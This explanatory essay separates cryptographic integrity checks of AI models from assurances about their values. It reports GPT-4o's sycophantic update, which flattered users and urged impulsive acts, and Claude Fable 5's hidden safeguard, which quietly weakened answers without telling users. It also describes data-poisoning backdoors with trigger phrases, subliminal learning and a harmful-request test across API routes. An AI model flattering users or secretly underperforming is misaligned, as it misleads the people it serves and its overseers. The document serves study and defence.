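# Integrity guarantees and value guarantees for AI systems: judging what a safety claim has shown

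## The two guarantees and how they differ

An integrity guarantee is a proof, under stated assumptions, that a specified AI system is unmodified or that it is the system that ran. A value guarantee is an assurance that an AI system pursues the goals people intended for it. Integrity guarantees come from cryptography, the mathematics of protecting data against tampering and eavesdropping. Value guarantees are the subject of AI alignment research, which has produced no proofs for large models, only evidence that varies a good deal in strength.

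People use the same words for both guarantees. When a company tells a regulator that it has "verified" a model, it may mean that nobody has tampered with the files or that the model does not deceive its users. A model can deceive its users even if nobody has tampered with its files, so the regulator needs to know which claim the company is making.

### Weights, hashes and signatures

A language model is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights, and a computer then combines them with a user's text to produce an answer. Nobody can reliably work out how a model will behave by reading its weights. But the weights are stored in files, and computer scientists have long known how to check whether a file has changed.

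They use a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Suppose a toy model has one weight, and its file holds the single character 0. A computer stores that character as eight bits. Flip the last bit and the file holds the character 1 instead. SHA-256, a standard hash function, gives these results for the two files:

| File contents | Bits in the file | First 16 of the hash's 64 characters |
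|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00110000 | 5feceb66ffc86f38 |
| 1 | 00110001 | 6b86b273ff34fce1 |

Even a file with a trillion weights gets a hash of only 64 characters, and flipping one bit anywhere in the file produces a completely different hash. Anyone who has the approved file's hash can therefore check a copy by recomputing the hash and comparing the two. The comparison shows whether the files differ but not by how much, since a trivial rounding difference and a wholesale swap of the model both produce a mismatch. A match also doesn't show whether the approved weights were good choices.

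A hash alone is not enough, because an intruder who can replace the model file can often replace the hash published beside it. Digital signatures solve this problem. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the file's hash with the secret key to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check the result. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that web browsers rely on the same technique to confirm that they have reached an authentic website. A valid signature on a model file shows that the holder of a particular key approved exactly those bits, but not that the holder had good reasons to approve them.

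The check's result is very nearly certain, provided that nobody can find a different file with the same hash or produce a valid signature without the secret key. It also requires that no thief has the key, that the public key belongs to the organisation it appears to belong to, and that nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the check. Some of these conditions are practical, while others rest on unproven mathematical assumptions. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) describes the assumption behind public-key schemes, which include digital signatures. For many of these schemes, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would yield an efficient solution to a particular mathematical problem, but how hard that problem is remains an open question.

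Some of those bets began to look worse in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US standards institute NIST designed to withstand quantum computers.

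Outsiders have tried to work out which cryptographic methods are affected, mostly from an advisory that the US National Security Agency published on 2 December. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, the basis of the P-256 and Ed25519 signature schemes, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin reads the advisory much the same way in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), and adds that RSA, an older method, still seems acceptable. Hurst is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves and RSA, so the same preferences would probably have appeared in December with or without a new attack. That is a fair reason not to read much into the list, but it doesn't affect the companies' own statement that some cryptography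 in current use is weaker than its users believed.

HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, had withstood two years of expert review when Anthropic set its model Claude Mythos Preview to work on it. In about 60 hours, the model found an attack that cut the expected work of recovering a key, at HAWK's smallest size, from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no signatures in real use were affected. But a forged signature passes the check exactly as a genuine one does. An integrity guarantee should therefore name its algorithm and give a date.

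### What a value claim has to cover

An integrity claim concerns a system and a reference copy. Both already exist, and a hash covers every bit of each, so checking the claim requires no extrapolation. A value claim covers every situation the system will meet, including future conversations, so testers can only check a sample and extrapolate from it.

If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* randomly chosen conversations all look clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 3,000 clean tests support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the model misbehaves in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a spring 2025 statement about a faulty release, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. If each user had one conversation a week, a failure rate just under one in a thousand would still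 mean almost half a million bad conversations every week.

This is also the favourable case, because it assumes that the testers drew their conversations at random from real use, which they can seldom do before release, and that the model behaves the same in testing as after release. Tests for hidden goals exist because the second assumption may be false.

An integrity check compares the system with a file, whereas a value claim depends on the intentions of people who disagree: the developer that trained the model, the business that built a product on it, the user, and third parties affected by the results. OpenAI conceded in the same statement that "a single default can't capture every preference". A claim that a model is "aligned" is therefore incomplete unless it says with whom. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, records one party's intentions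 at one date, and a tester can compare behaviour with it. The document can also be wrong or fail to cover the case at hand.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification describes the right product. A bridge that matches its drawings passes verification, but it fails validation if the drawings assume ten-tonne lorries and the road carries forty-tonne ones. An integrity check does less than either. For the bridge, it would show that nobody has removed a bolt since the inspector's visit. A value guarantee needs both verification and validation, because the specification must capture the right intentions and the model must meet it even in situations nobody tested.

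### Two failures and what an integrity check would have caught

An AI system can behave well or badly whether or not it is intact, which gives four combinations. In the table, "intact" means the system matches the version its developer approved.

| | Behaved well | Behaved badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Intact** | The outcome everyone wants | OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 |
| **Altered** | An engineer fixes a fault without asking anyone, and the fix works | xAI's Grok chatbot on X, May 2025 |

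OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, scoring their answers with several reward signals and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

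In review, the update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy that might have backed them up. The company weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

A perfect integrity check would have caught none of this, because OpenAI trained, approved and served those weights, so every hash would have matched. The fault lay in verification, since OpenAI had not tested the model against the part of the Model Spec that already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

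The trial users, however, approved of the update. It counts as a failure because OpenAI's written intentions, and its later judgement of what was good for users, took precedence over those users' immediate preference. Most people would probably accept that ranking, but no test result could have supplied it.

OpenAI began the repair late on Sunday by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A check that compared Sunday night's system with Friday's approved release would have flagged the new prompt even though it was an improvement, so the reference has to be updated whenever the developer approves a change. An integrity check would have been useful during the rollback, because it could have confirmed which version each server was running.

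According to a statement from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reproduced by VentureBeat, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on the social network X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The change bypassed the company's review process and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. After the change, Grok began replying about "white genocide" in South Africa to people who had asked about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got such a reply to a photograph from a dog show. She told Newsday (2025) that someone had evidently hard-coded the answer, because the replies kept making nearly identical points.

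xAI described a change to the prompt and mentioned none to the weights, so even a perfect integrity check would have passed if it covered only the weights. A check that included the prompt could have blocked the edit before the first bad reply.

Even so, the check would have failed because the approval was missing, not because of the content. It would have passed if a manager with the right permissions had approved the same words. Newsday quotes the investor Paul Graham, who worried at the time about AI systems being "editorialized on the fly by those who controlled them". Integrity guarantees offer little protection against that, because they restrict only people who lack the authority to change the system.

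Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced them to an update of its own code on 7 July. If that update had the usual approval, the July incident belongs in the same cell as GPT-4o.

### Questions for any safety claim

Someone who has to judge a safety claim can start by asking what was compared with what, by whom, and under which assumptions.

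The reference needs to be checked as carefully as the system. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts so that anyone could review them. In July, the programmer Simon Willison searched the published history for a sentence that xAI had blamed for the antisemitic replies, and it wasn't there. xAI was updating the public copy by hand. An outsider who relied on that copy would have been reading different instructions from the ones in use.

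OpenAI and xAI each did the comparing themselves and were reporting on their own conduct. OpenAI's account gains some credibility from its admissions, including that the company overrode its own testers. VentureBeat pointed out that xAI gave no names and no technical detail about how the edit got past review. Grok's place in the "altered" row therefore depends on xAI's statement that nobody with authority had approved the change.

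The assumptions behind an integrity claim usually fit on a page, such as which algorithm was used, who holds the keys, and which parts of the system the check covered. The assumptions behind a value claim are harder to list, and the people making the claim may not have noticed all of them. When OpenAI decided to launch in April 2025, for example, it was in effect assuming that a model people liked in a short trial would also be good for them.

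## Listing what has to stay unmodified

An integrity claim has to specify what it covers, and "the model" is too vague. One name can stand for many sets of weights. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, counted ten documented releases behind that name over nineteen months. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same weights under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Fable has extra safeguards that block many biology and cybersecurity requests, but the weights of both models have the same hash.

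What people actually use is a served system, meaning everything that shapes an answer: weights, prompts, filters, sampling settings, software, tools, memory and routing.

### The parts of a served system

| Part | What a change can do | Would a hash of the weights show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Alter any behaviour, slightly or completely | Yes, unless the change sits in a separate add-on file |
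| Prompts | Alter tone, topics and readiness to refuse | No |
| Filters | Block, replace or weaken particular answers | No |
| Sampling settings | Make unlikely answers more or less common | No |
| Software | Cut off long conversations or round numbers differently | No |
| Tools | Turn words into actions, such as sending an email | No |
| Memory | Carry facts and habits from old tasks into new ones | No |
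| Routing | Send the request to a different model | Only if someone takes the hash on the machine that answered |

Even a short prompt can affect safety. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests, and measured separately how well each model told the two apart and how readily it refused. All 13 refused more readily under prompts that favoured refusing than under prompts that favoured answering. Their ability to tell the requests apart changed less. So the weights seem to determine much of a model's ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, while whoever writes the prompt can change how readily the model refuses.

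Developers also use prompts to fix problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable and Mythos, the safety document released with the models, reports that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. The company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its website, claude.ai. Many businesses use the model through an API, which connects it to their own software, and write their own prompts. These businesses get the same weights but don't automatically get the fix.

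A model's answers can differ greatly between its website and its API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score a pseudo-scientific claim, and the scores from Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 15.0 through the API and 35.7 through the website. A Grok model gave similar scores both ways in November 2025, but in another round it consistently gave 75 through the API and zeros through the website. Because the gap varies in size and direction, a fixed adjustment can't correct for it.

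Sampling settings work differently, because they act after the model has done its calculation. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software uses those probabilities to pick one at random. Temperature, a single number in a configuration file, sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Suppose a model given a harmful request has a 90% chance of starting a refusal and a 10% chance of starting to comply at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so the chance of complying falls about eightfold, to 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%.

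The company running the model also matters, because some hosts serve compressed copies, which can behave differently. Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found 23 providers offering DeepSeek-V3.1 alone. Li and colleagues, whose company routes requests between such hosts, therefore define a service by eight things, including the provider, the usable conversation length and the time of measurement. Their list suits a buyer, since it includes price and speed, which few safety claims need, but it has no separate entry for prompts or filters, which nearly all safety claims need. Filters vary by host. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering to GPT-5 models by default, and that OpenAI's own API does not have this filtering.

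### One Gemini name, two rates of harmful answers

In June 2026 a researcher working alone tested how much behaviour can differ under the same model name. The experiment sent the same 100 harmful requests to gemini-3.1-pro-preview at the same time through Google's own API and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Both routes used the same system prompt, which urged the model to be as helpful as possible and labelled the conversations as training data.

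A panel of eleven other AI models then judged the answers. By the median judgement, 57% of the answers obtained through OpenRouter were harmful, compared with 12% of those obtained through Google.

The researcher also used a stricter measure that counted only answers with an explicit "accepted" tag. On this measure, the first run had 57 acceptances out of 100 through OpenRouter and 6 out of 99 through Google. It exaggerates the ratio because most answers through Google were ordinary prose with no tag, so the program missed some that complied. The panel's figures are a better guide to the gap between the routes.

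But only the tag count tracks the change over time. OpenRouter reported a dated version string ending in 20260219, which a reader would take to mean one fixed release. In five runs over twelve days, acceptances under that string were 57, 57, 35, 39 and 19. Individual answers were noisy, with 36 of the 100 decisions flipping between the first two runs even though the total didn't change. But the fall from 57 to 19 is about six standard errors, which is far too large to be due to chance.

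Something in the served system differed between the routes, and something changed over those twelve days, but the experiment can't show what. The weights may have been identical throughout, and a hidden prompt or another setting may have made the difference. OpenRouter may also have altered the requests before passing them on. The researcher later selected two routes within OpenRouter, which returned the same version string but gave 27 and 2 acceptances. However, OpenRouter itself had labelled those routes.

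The test also covered only one model name and one router, and its single author used a prompt chosen to draw out bad behaviour. The result does refute the general assumption that a safety score earned under a name and version string applies wherever they appear. But 57% is not an estimate of the rate ordinary users meet, and the result doesn't show that most model names have gaps this large.

At present, outsiders can usually identify a model only by its name. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that serve their own models and found that none lets outsiders confirm whether the system answering a request is the one in the published safety tests. The barrier doesn't seem to be technical, since the hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployment by a hash.

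### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

The Gemini experiment does not establish the cause. For Claude Fable 5, the developer described the cause in a document that it revised two days later.

Anthropic released Fable on 9 June 2026 with several new safeguards. If a request touched on cybersecurity or biology, the system handed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. For requests for help with developing frontier language models, Anthropic wrote that Fable would still answer, but less effectively, without falling back to another model, and that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user." Willison (2026) and the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, both preserved the original wording.

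The company listed three possible methods: modifying the prompt, using steering vectors (numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (training a small set of extra weights that can be stored separately from the original ones). None of these needs to change the original weights file, so a hash of that file could have matched during every weakened answer.

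Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. At that rate, an outsider would need roughly 10,000 random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected answer, and would then have to recognise it. An auditor who never asked about training pipelines or chip design might never trigger the safeguard.

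Anthropic said it added the restriction because Fable could speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the company wanted a restriction that would also stop people willing to break the terms. It explained the secrecy only afterwards, in a statement that Willison reproduced. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company could ship a hidden safeguard sooner and make it narrower, with very few false alarms.

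The policy drew strong criticism. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for the same research. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted that the company had the right to impose the visible restrictions and asked why this one couldn't be visible too.

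thezvi thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep Fable out of rivals' training work, but that 0.03% was the wrong number to look at. Anyone who got an odd answer about machine learning could now suspect sabotage, and had no way to check. This seems to be the most serious objection, because it holds even if Anthropic's estimate was exactly right.

By 10 June Anthropic had told reporters it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The system card's changelog records the revision on 11 June. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests now go to Opus with a notice, while the API blocks them by default and returns a reason. Anthropic warned that the visible version would cause more false alarms, so the change also inconvenienced ordinary users.

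The case also exposes a weak inference in the launch announcement. Anthropic had run its automated alignment assessment on Mythos and reasoned that Fable would be similarly aligned, "given that they are the same underlying model". That follows only if Fable's additional safeguards don't change the assessed behaviours. Deception was one of those behaviours, and on launch day one safeguard made Fable hold back without saying so. Anthropic didn't rely on the inference alone, since the card also has a section on tests of Fable with its safeguards on.

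As with the GPT-4o update, the developer had approved what it served, so even a check of the whole system would have passed. A complete public list of parts would still have helped, because Anthropic would have had to list the safeguard or publish a false list.

### Commitments that cover the whole system

Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out the values it trains Claude to have, says that Claude should either do its best or be open about where it is falling short. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, points out that the hidden safeguard plausibly undermined this norm without changing the training goal. The same method could make a model less honest on one sensitive topic, or biased towards one government, for a handful of selected users. Forethought concludes that promises about how a company trains a model are not enough.

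It proposes that companies either apply their existing specifications equally to every deployed system or publish a separate "system spec" describing how the whole system behaves. Companies would also pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers only under certain conditions, and would prominently disclose the permitted ones. An employee who found a breach could then point to a clear promise.

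The line may be hard to draw. thezvi argues that every serious AI company already suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, often through training. A company can also reasonably want to keep a filter's exact trigger secret, but it can still disclose that the filter exists, what subject it covers and what happens when it fires. Forethought itself says such pledges offer rather weak protection until third parties can verify them.

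Under Abraham and Bucknall's more mechanical proposal, a company would have to log and disclose any change to a listed component, such as a prompt, filter or routing rule, within a fixed period. Larger shifts in measured behaviour would require new documentation or tests. This avoids arguments over whether a prompt edit was "material", although companies could still tune their systems to the tests that trigger the heavier duties.

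### When behaviour changes and no file does

Even if the list is complete and every part on it stays unmodified, the model's behaviour can change. Each answer also depends on the earlier conversation and any other text in the model's input, so the same weights can give different answers to the same question.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, had them talk or read for a while, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts. The models' actions also changed, but these changes did not always match the changes in their stated views. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated view in 24.9%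 of cases but its choice of action in 40.0%, so an auditor who only asked for its opinion would have missed much of the change.

Newer models drift as well. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 models through long coding sessions and found substantial drift in 17, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Their answers to plain factual questions barely changed. Summarising old parts of a session, which software often does to save space, did not reliably reset the drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured models' internal activity and found that models stayed close to their usual assistant character when coding, but moved away from it in conversations about philosophy or a user's emotional troubles. Its conversations lasted at most 15 turns, which may be why coding looked safer than it did in *ContextEcho*.

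Memory carries such effects from one task to the next. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that involves no attacker. An office assistant reads two accurate emails, one giving an employee £15,000 in severance and the other giving a colleague £25,000. It stores the summary that European staff get £15,000 to £25,000. When a third employee later asks what to expect, the assistant promises £20,000.

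Al-Tawaha and colleagues asked an assistant the same questions using frozen copies of its memory from different stages, and compared the answers with those of the same model without memory. Violations caused by memory rose as ordinary material accumulated. The researchers chose questions likely to cause trouble, so the violation rates don't describe everyday use, but a random sample of ordinary questions showed the same upward trend at a lower level. A safety test on a new assistant with an empty memory therefore measures its behavior when violations are least likely.

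For systems that keep learning, "unmodified" needs a different definition. If a system updates its own weights, each update changes the hash, so a check against the original fails even when the system is working as intended. If it learns only through stored notes, the hash of its weights will still match even as its behaviour changes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can distort stored facts, a clumsy workaround can become a habit, and accumulated biases can lead an agent to depart from its original instructions.

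An integrity guarantee can still cover the starting state, the rules for updating it and the record of what went in. One way to cover the record is to chain hashes, computing each from the previous hash and the latest entry: *h<sub>t</sub>* = *H*(*h*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *x<sub>t</sub>*). Anyone who holds a trusted copy of the latest hash can then detect a deleted or edited entry. They would know exactly what the system had learned from, but would still have to test the resulting system.

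### What an identity claim must name

A claim may cover less than the whole served system, as long as it says so. Someone reading one can check it against this list:

- the hash of the weights, their numerical precision, and any add-on weights
- the system prompt, and any text the provider inserts into users' messages
- each filter or other intervention, with its version, the subject that triggers it, its effect on the answer, and whether the user is told
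- the sampling settings
- the serving software and the longest conversation it accepts
- the tools the system can use, and what it may do with them without asking
- the state of its memory, who or what can add to it, and which outside sources it can retrieve
- the provider and interface, and every other model that may answer instead
- the date of the check, and which changes would end the claim
- any of these parts that the check left out

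## Signing the model files and recording how they were made

Someone who receives a model can check its files without trusting whoever delivered them. The main standard for this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), published in 2025 by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. It covers whatever files the developer puts in the model's folder, usually including the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into small units called tokens for the model to read. Filters, routing and memory are normally elsewhere in the served system, so a signature on the folder doesn't cover them.

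### From three files to one signature

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that treats all of a model's files as one unit. With Sigstore, a public signing service, the process has five steps:

1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a single document, called a manifest.
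3. It signs the manifest and stores the result in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
4. It records the signing in a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to edit old ones.
5. The user's software checks the signature, the signer's identity and the log entry, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

With Sigstore, developers also don't have to guard a secret key for years. A developer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a new key to that account. The key exists only in the computer's memory. The log entry has a timestamp, so users can later confirm that the developer signed while the certificate was valid.

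Suppose a toy model has three files, each holding a single character. The manifest would contain these hashes:

| File | Contents | First 16 of the hash's 64 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0 | 5feceb66ffc86f38 |
| Configuration | 2 | d4735e3a265e16ee |
| Tokenizer | 3 | 4e07408562bedb8b |

An attacker replaces the weights with a file holding the character 1. The user's software computes a hash beginning 6b86b273, finds 5feceb66 in the manifest and rejects the whole model, even though the other two files match. If the attacker also changes the manifest to match the new file, the developer's signature no longer matches the manifest. The attacker could sign the new manifest from another account, and that signature would be valid but carry the wrong name. Users therefore have to decide in advance whose signature they will accept.

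Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if each file were signed separately, users could mix files from different releases and every signature would still pass. Signing a manifest of all the files prevents this. In Red Hat's demonstration, a signed IBM model passed verification, then failed after the tester deleted its configuration file. But a manifest doesn't stop an attacker from supplying a complete older release with its genuine signature, so users also need to know which version is current.

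### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature made through Sigstore shows that someone who could log in to a particular account signed exactly these files at a particular time. To conclude that the developer meant to release this model, a user must also assume that the developer controlled the account and that the files were correct when they were signed.

Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that Sigstore may issue a certificate to the wrong person if an attacker takes over an account, the company that runs the login, or Sigstore's own certificate service. Users' software should accept only certificates that appear in a public log, so that the account's real owner can discover the fraud, but Sigstore leaves it to owners to check the log. If no outsider monitors the logs, misbehaviour by Sigstore's own services may also go unnoticed.

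Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing software, put this more strongly, suggesting that monitoring the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing a model under the company's name. The security documentation supports only the weaker claim that a company monitoring the log can discover such a release afterwards.

The second assumption depends partly on when the signing happens. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, automatically signed each model as its author uploaded it. This is convenient, but a model tampered with between the end of training and the upload would still get a valid signature. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

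CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) states that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Yet it also suggests that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence when a model fails. That doesn't follow, because a developer can correctly sign a carelessly trained model. Red Hat lists protection against data poisoning among the benefits of signing, but signing protects only against changes made after the signature.

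The choice of algorithm also matters because doubts about elliptic curves arose in December 2026. Developers who use their own key and follow the instructions in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) create that key on P-256, one of the curves in doubt. The software also accepts larger curves for keys held in special hardware. An auditor should ask which curve the developer used.

### Signed records and signed malware

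Developers can sign a model's files and also statements about the model. CoSAI gives examples such as "model X came from process P with inputs I" and "model X has property P", each followed by the name of whoever vouches for it. The signature shows who made the statement and whether it has been edited since. If a company signs a statement that its model scored 95% on a safety test, the signature proves that the company made the claim, but the score could still be wrong.

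A provenance record is a signed statement of how a model was made, from what and by whom. Two standards from ordinary software supply most of what is needed to make such records. The in-toto standard provides a format for the statements, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the systems that produce them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes provenance records for language models. Each would list the datasets, training scripts, software versions, settings, random seeds and hardware, along with the hash of the resulting model. A company could then automatically set aside any model with a missing or unacceptable record.

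The reliability of these records depends on the security of the system that makes them, as an attack on 11 May 2026 showed. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack, a set of open-source packages for programmers. An automated process ran their code with the project's own permissions, and the code left malicious files in storage shared with other processes. When TanStack's genuine release process loaded those files, they stole the process's login token and used it to publish 84 malicious package files. The malicious code was a worm, and it then spread to more than 170 packages, including some belonging to the AI company Mistral.

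The TanStack packages had valid signatures and provenance records that correctly named the project, the release process and the build service. The build service met SLSA Level 2, which requires a hosted service to produce an authenticated record (SLSA, 2026). Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing signing credentials, which would have blocked this route. Even at Level 3, a record shows only that the service faithfully turned the source code into a package, and that code may itself be malicious.

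The attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, exploited the same weakness. Attackers broke into the company's build system and installed a tool that inserted malicious code during each build. SolarWinds then signed the tampered update with its real key. CoSAI cites the case as a leaked signing key, whereas SLSA classifies it as a compromised build system. SLSA's classification fits the events better and points to a different remedy, because short-lived keys limit the damage from a leak but wouldn't have stopped SolarWinds from signing the tampered update itself.

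SLSA also says that it doesn't address organisations that deliberately produce malicious software. Its example is SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program that was malicious. SpySheriff's makers could have signed every release and kept perfect records.

### Proving that the recorded training produced the weights

Google (2023) compared training a model to building a program from source code. The comparison works for keeping records but not for checking them. For many programs, an independent party can repeat the build and get a file with the same hash. Repeating a training run seldom gives an identical file. Thousands of chips work in parallel and may add numbers in a different order each time. Computers round as they add, so the totals differ slightly, and later training steps build on those differences. Two honest runs with the same data and code can therefore produce weights with different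 hashes.

An auditor could instead repeat a few training steps. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne (2026) list what a developer might have to save at each step, including the weights before and after, the settings, the random seeds and the batch of data. At two bytes per weight, one snapshot of a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, so a run of 100,000 steps would need 200 petabytes for the weights alone.

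Checking a sample of training steps can miss a small change. Suppose a developer secretly adds 250 documents to the training data, each in a separate step. Only 0.25% of the steps would differ from the record, so an auditor would need about 1,200 random checks for a 95% chance of hitting one. The auditor would also have to distinguish the effect of a single extra document from rounding differences. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into exactly repeatable training and records that take fewer resources to keep.

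The techniques differ widely in maturity. Signing finished files is already routine in some places. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has since March 2025 signed all of its own models that it publishes in its NGC catalogue. The open-source signing package works, but in October 2025 its developers still labelled it "alpha" and were building a tool to monitor the log.

Training records are less advanced. Tan and colleagues offer a design and a plan for testing it, but no results yet. They consider a framework that joins software records to AI-specific ones an open problem. Sun and Evans (2026), of Dell, had combined existing tools into a working system, but said at a conference in October 2026 that established frameworks such as SLSA and in-toto still did not cover AI models. Proving that particular data and code produced a frontier model's weights remains a research goal.

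### Why a true training record leaves the goals open

Even if that proof existed and an auditor could confirm every entry in a model's training record, the model might have learned something its developer didn't intend.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into otherwise clean training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to produce a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The model was supposed to write normally until it saw the phrase and then produce gibberish.

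A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked on models of every size tested. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For the 13-billion-weight model, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

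A provenance record for one of these models could be completely accurate. It would contain the hash of the dataset, including the poisoned documents, and anyone who repeated the training would get another poisoned model.

Gibberish is a crude effect, very different from a hidden goal. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. In a second experiment, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-weight model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. In a third, which came closer to a real safety failure, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. None of these experiments used a frontier-size model.

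An attacker can compensate for a filter by planting more documents. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to compromise a model and a filter removes 99.9% of them, the attacker has to plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would still be only about 0.0003% of the data for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. They assume that 250 documents would also be enough for models hundreds of times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested, and they don't account for the harmless text that a strict filter would remove.

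Inspecting the data may not be enough either, because harmful examples don't have to look harmful. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the method in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the answers made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators, train a "student" model on them, and ask for its favourite animal. The student sometimes picks cats, although its new training data mentions no animals.

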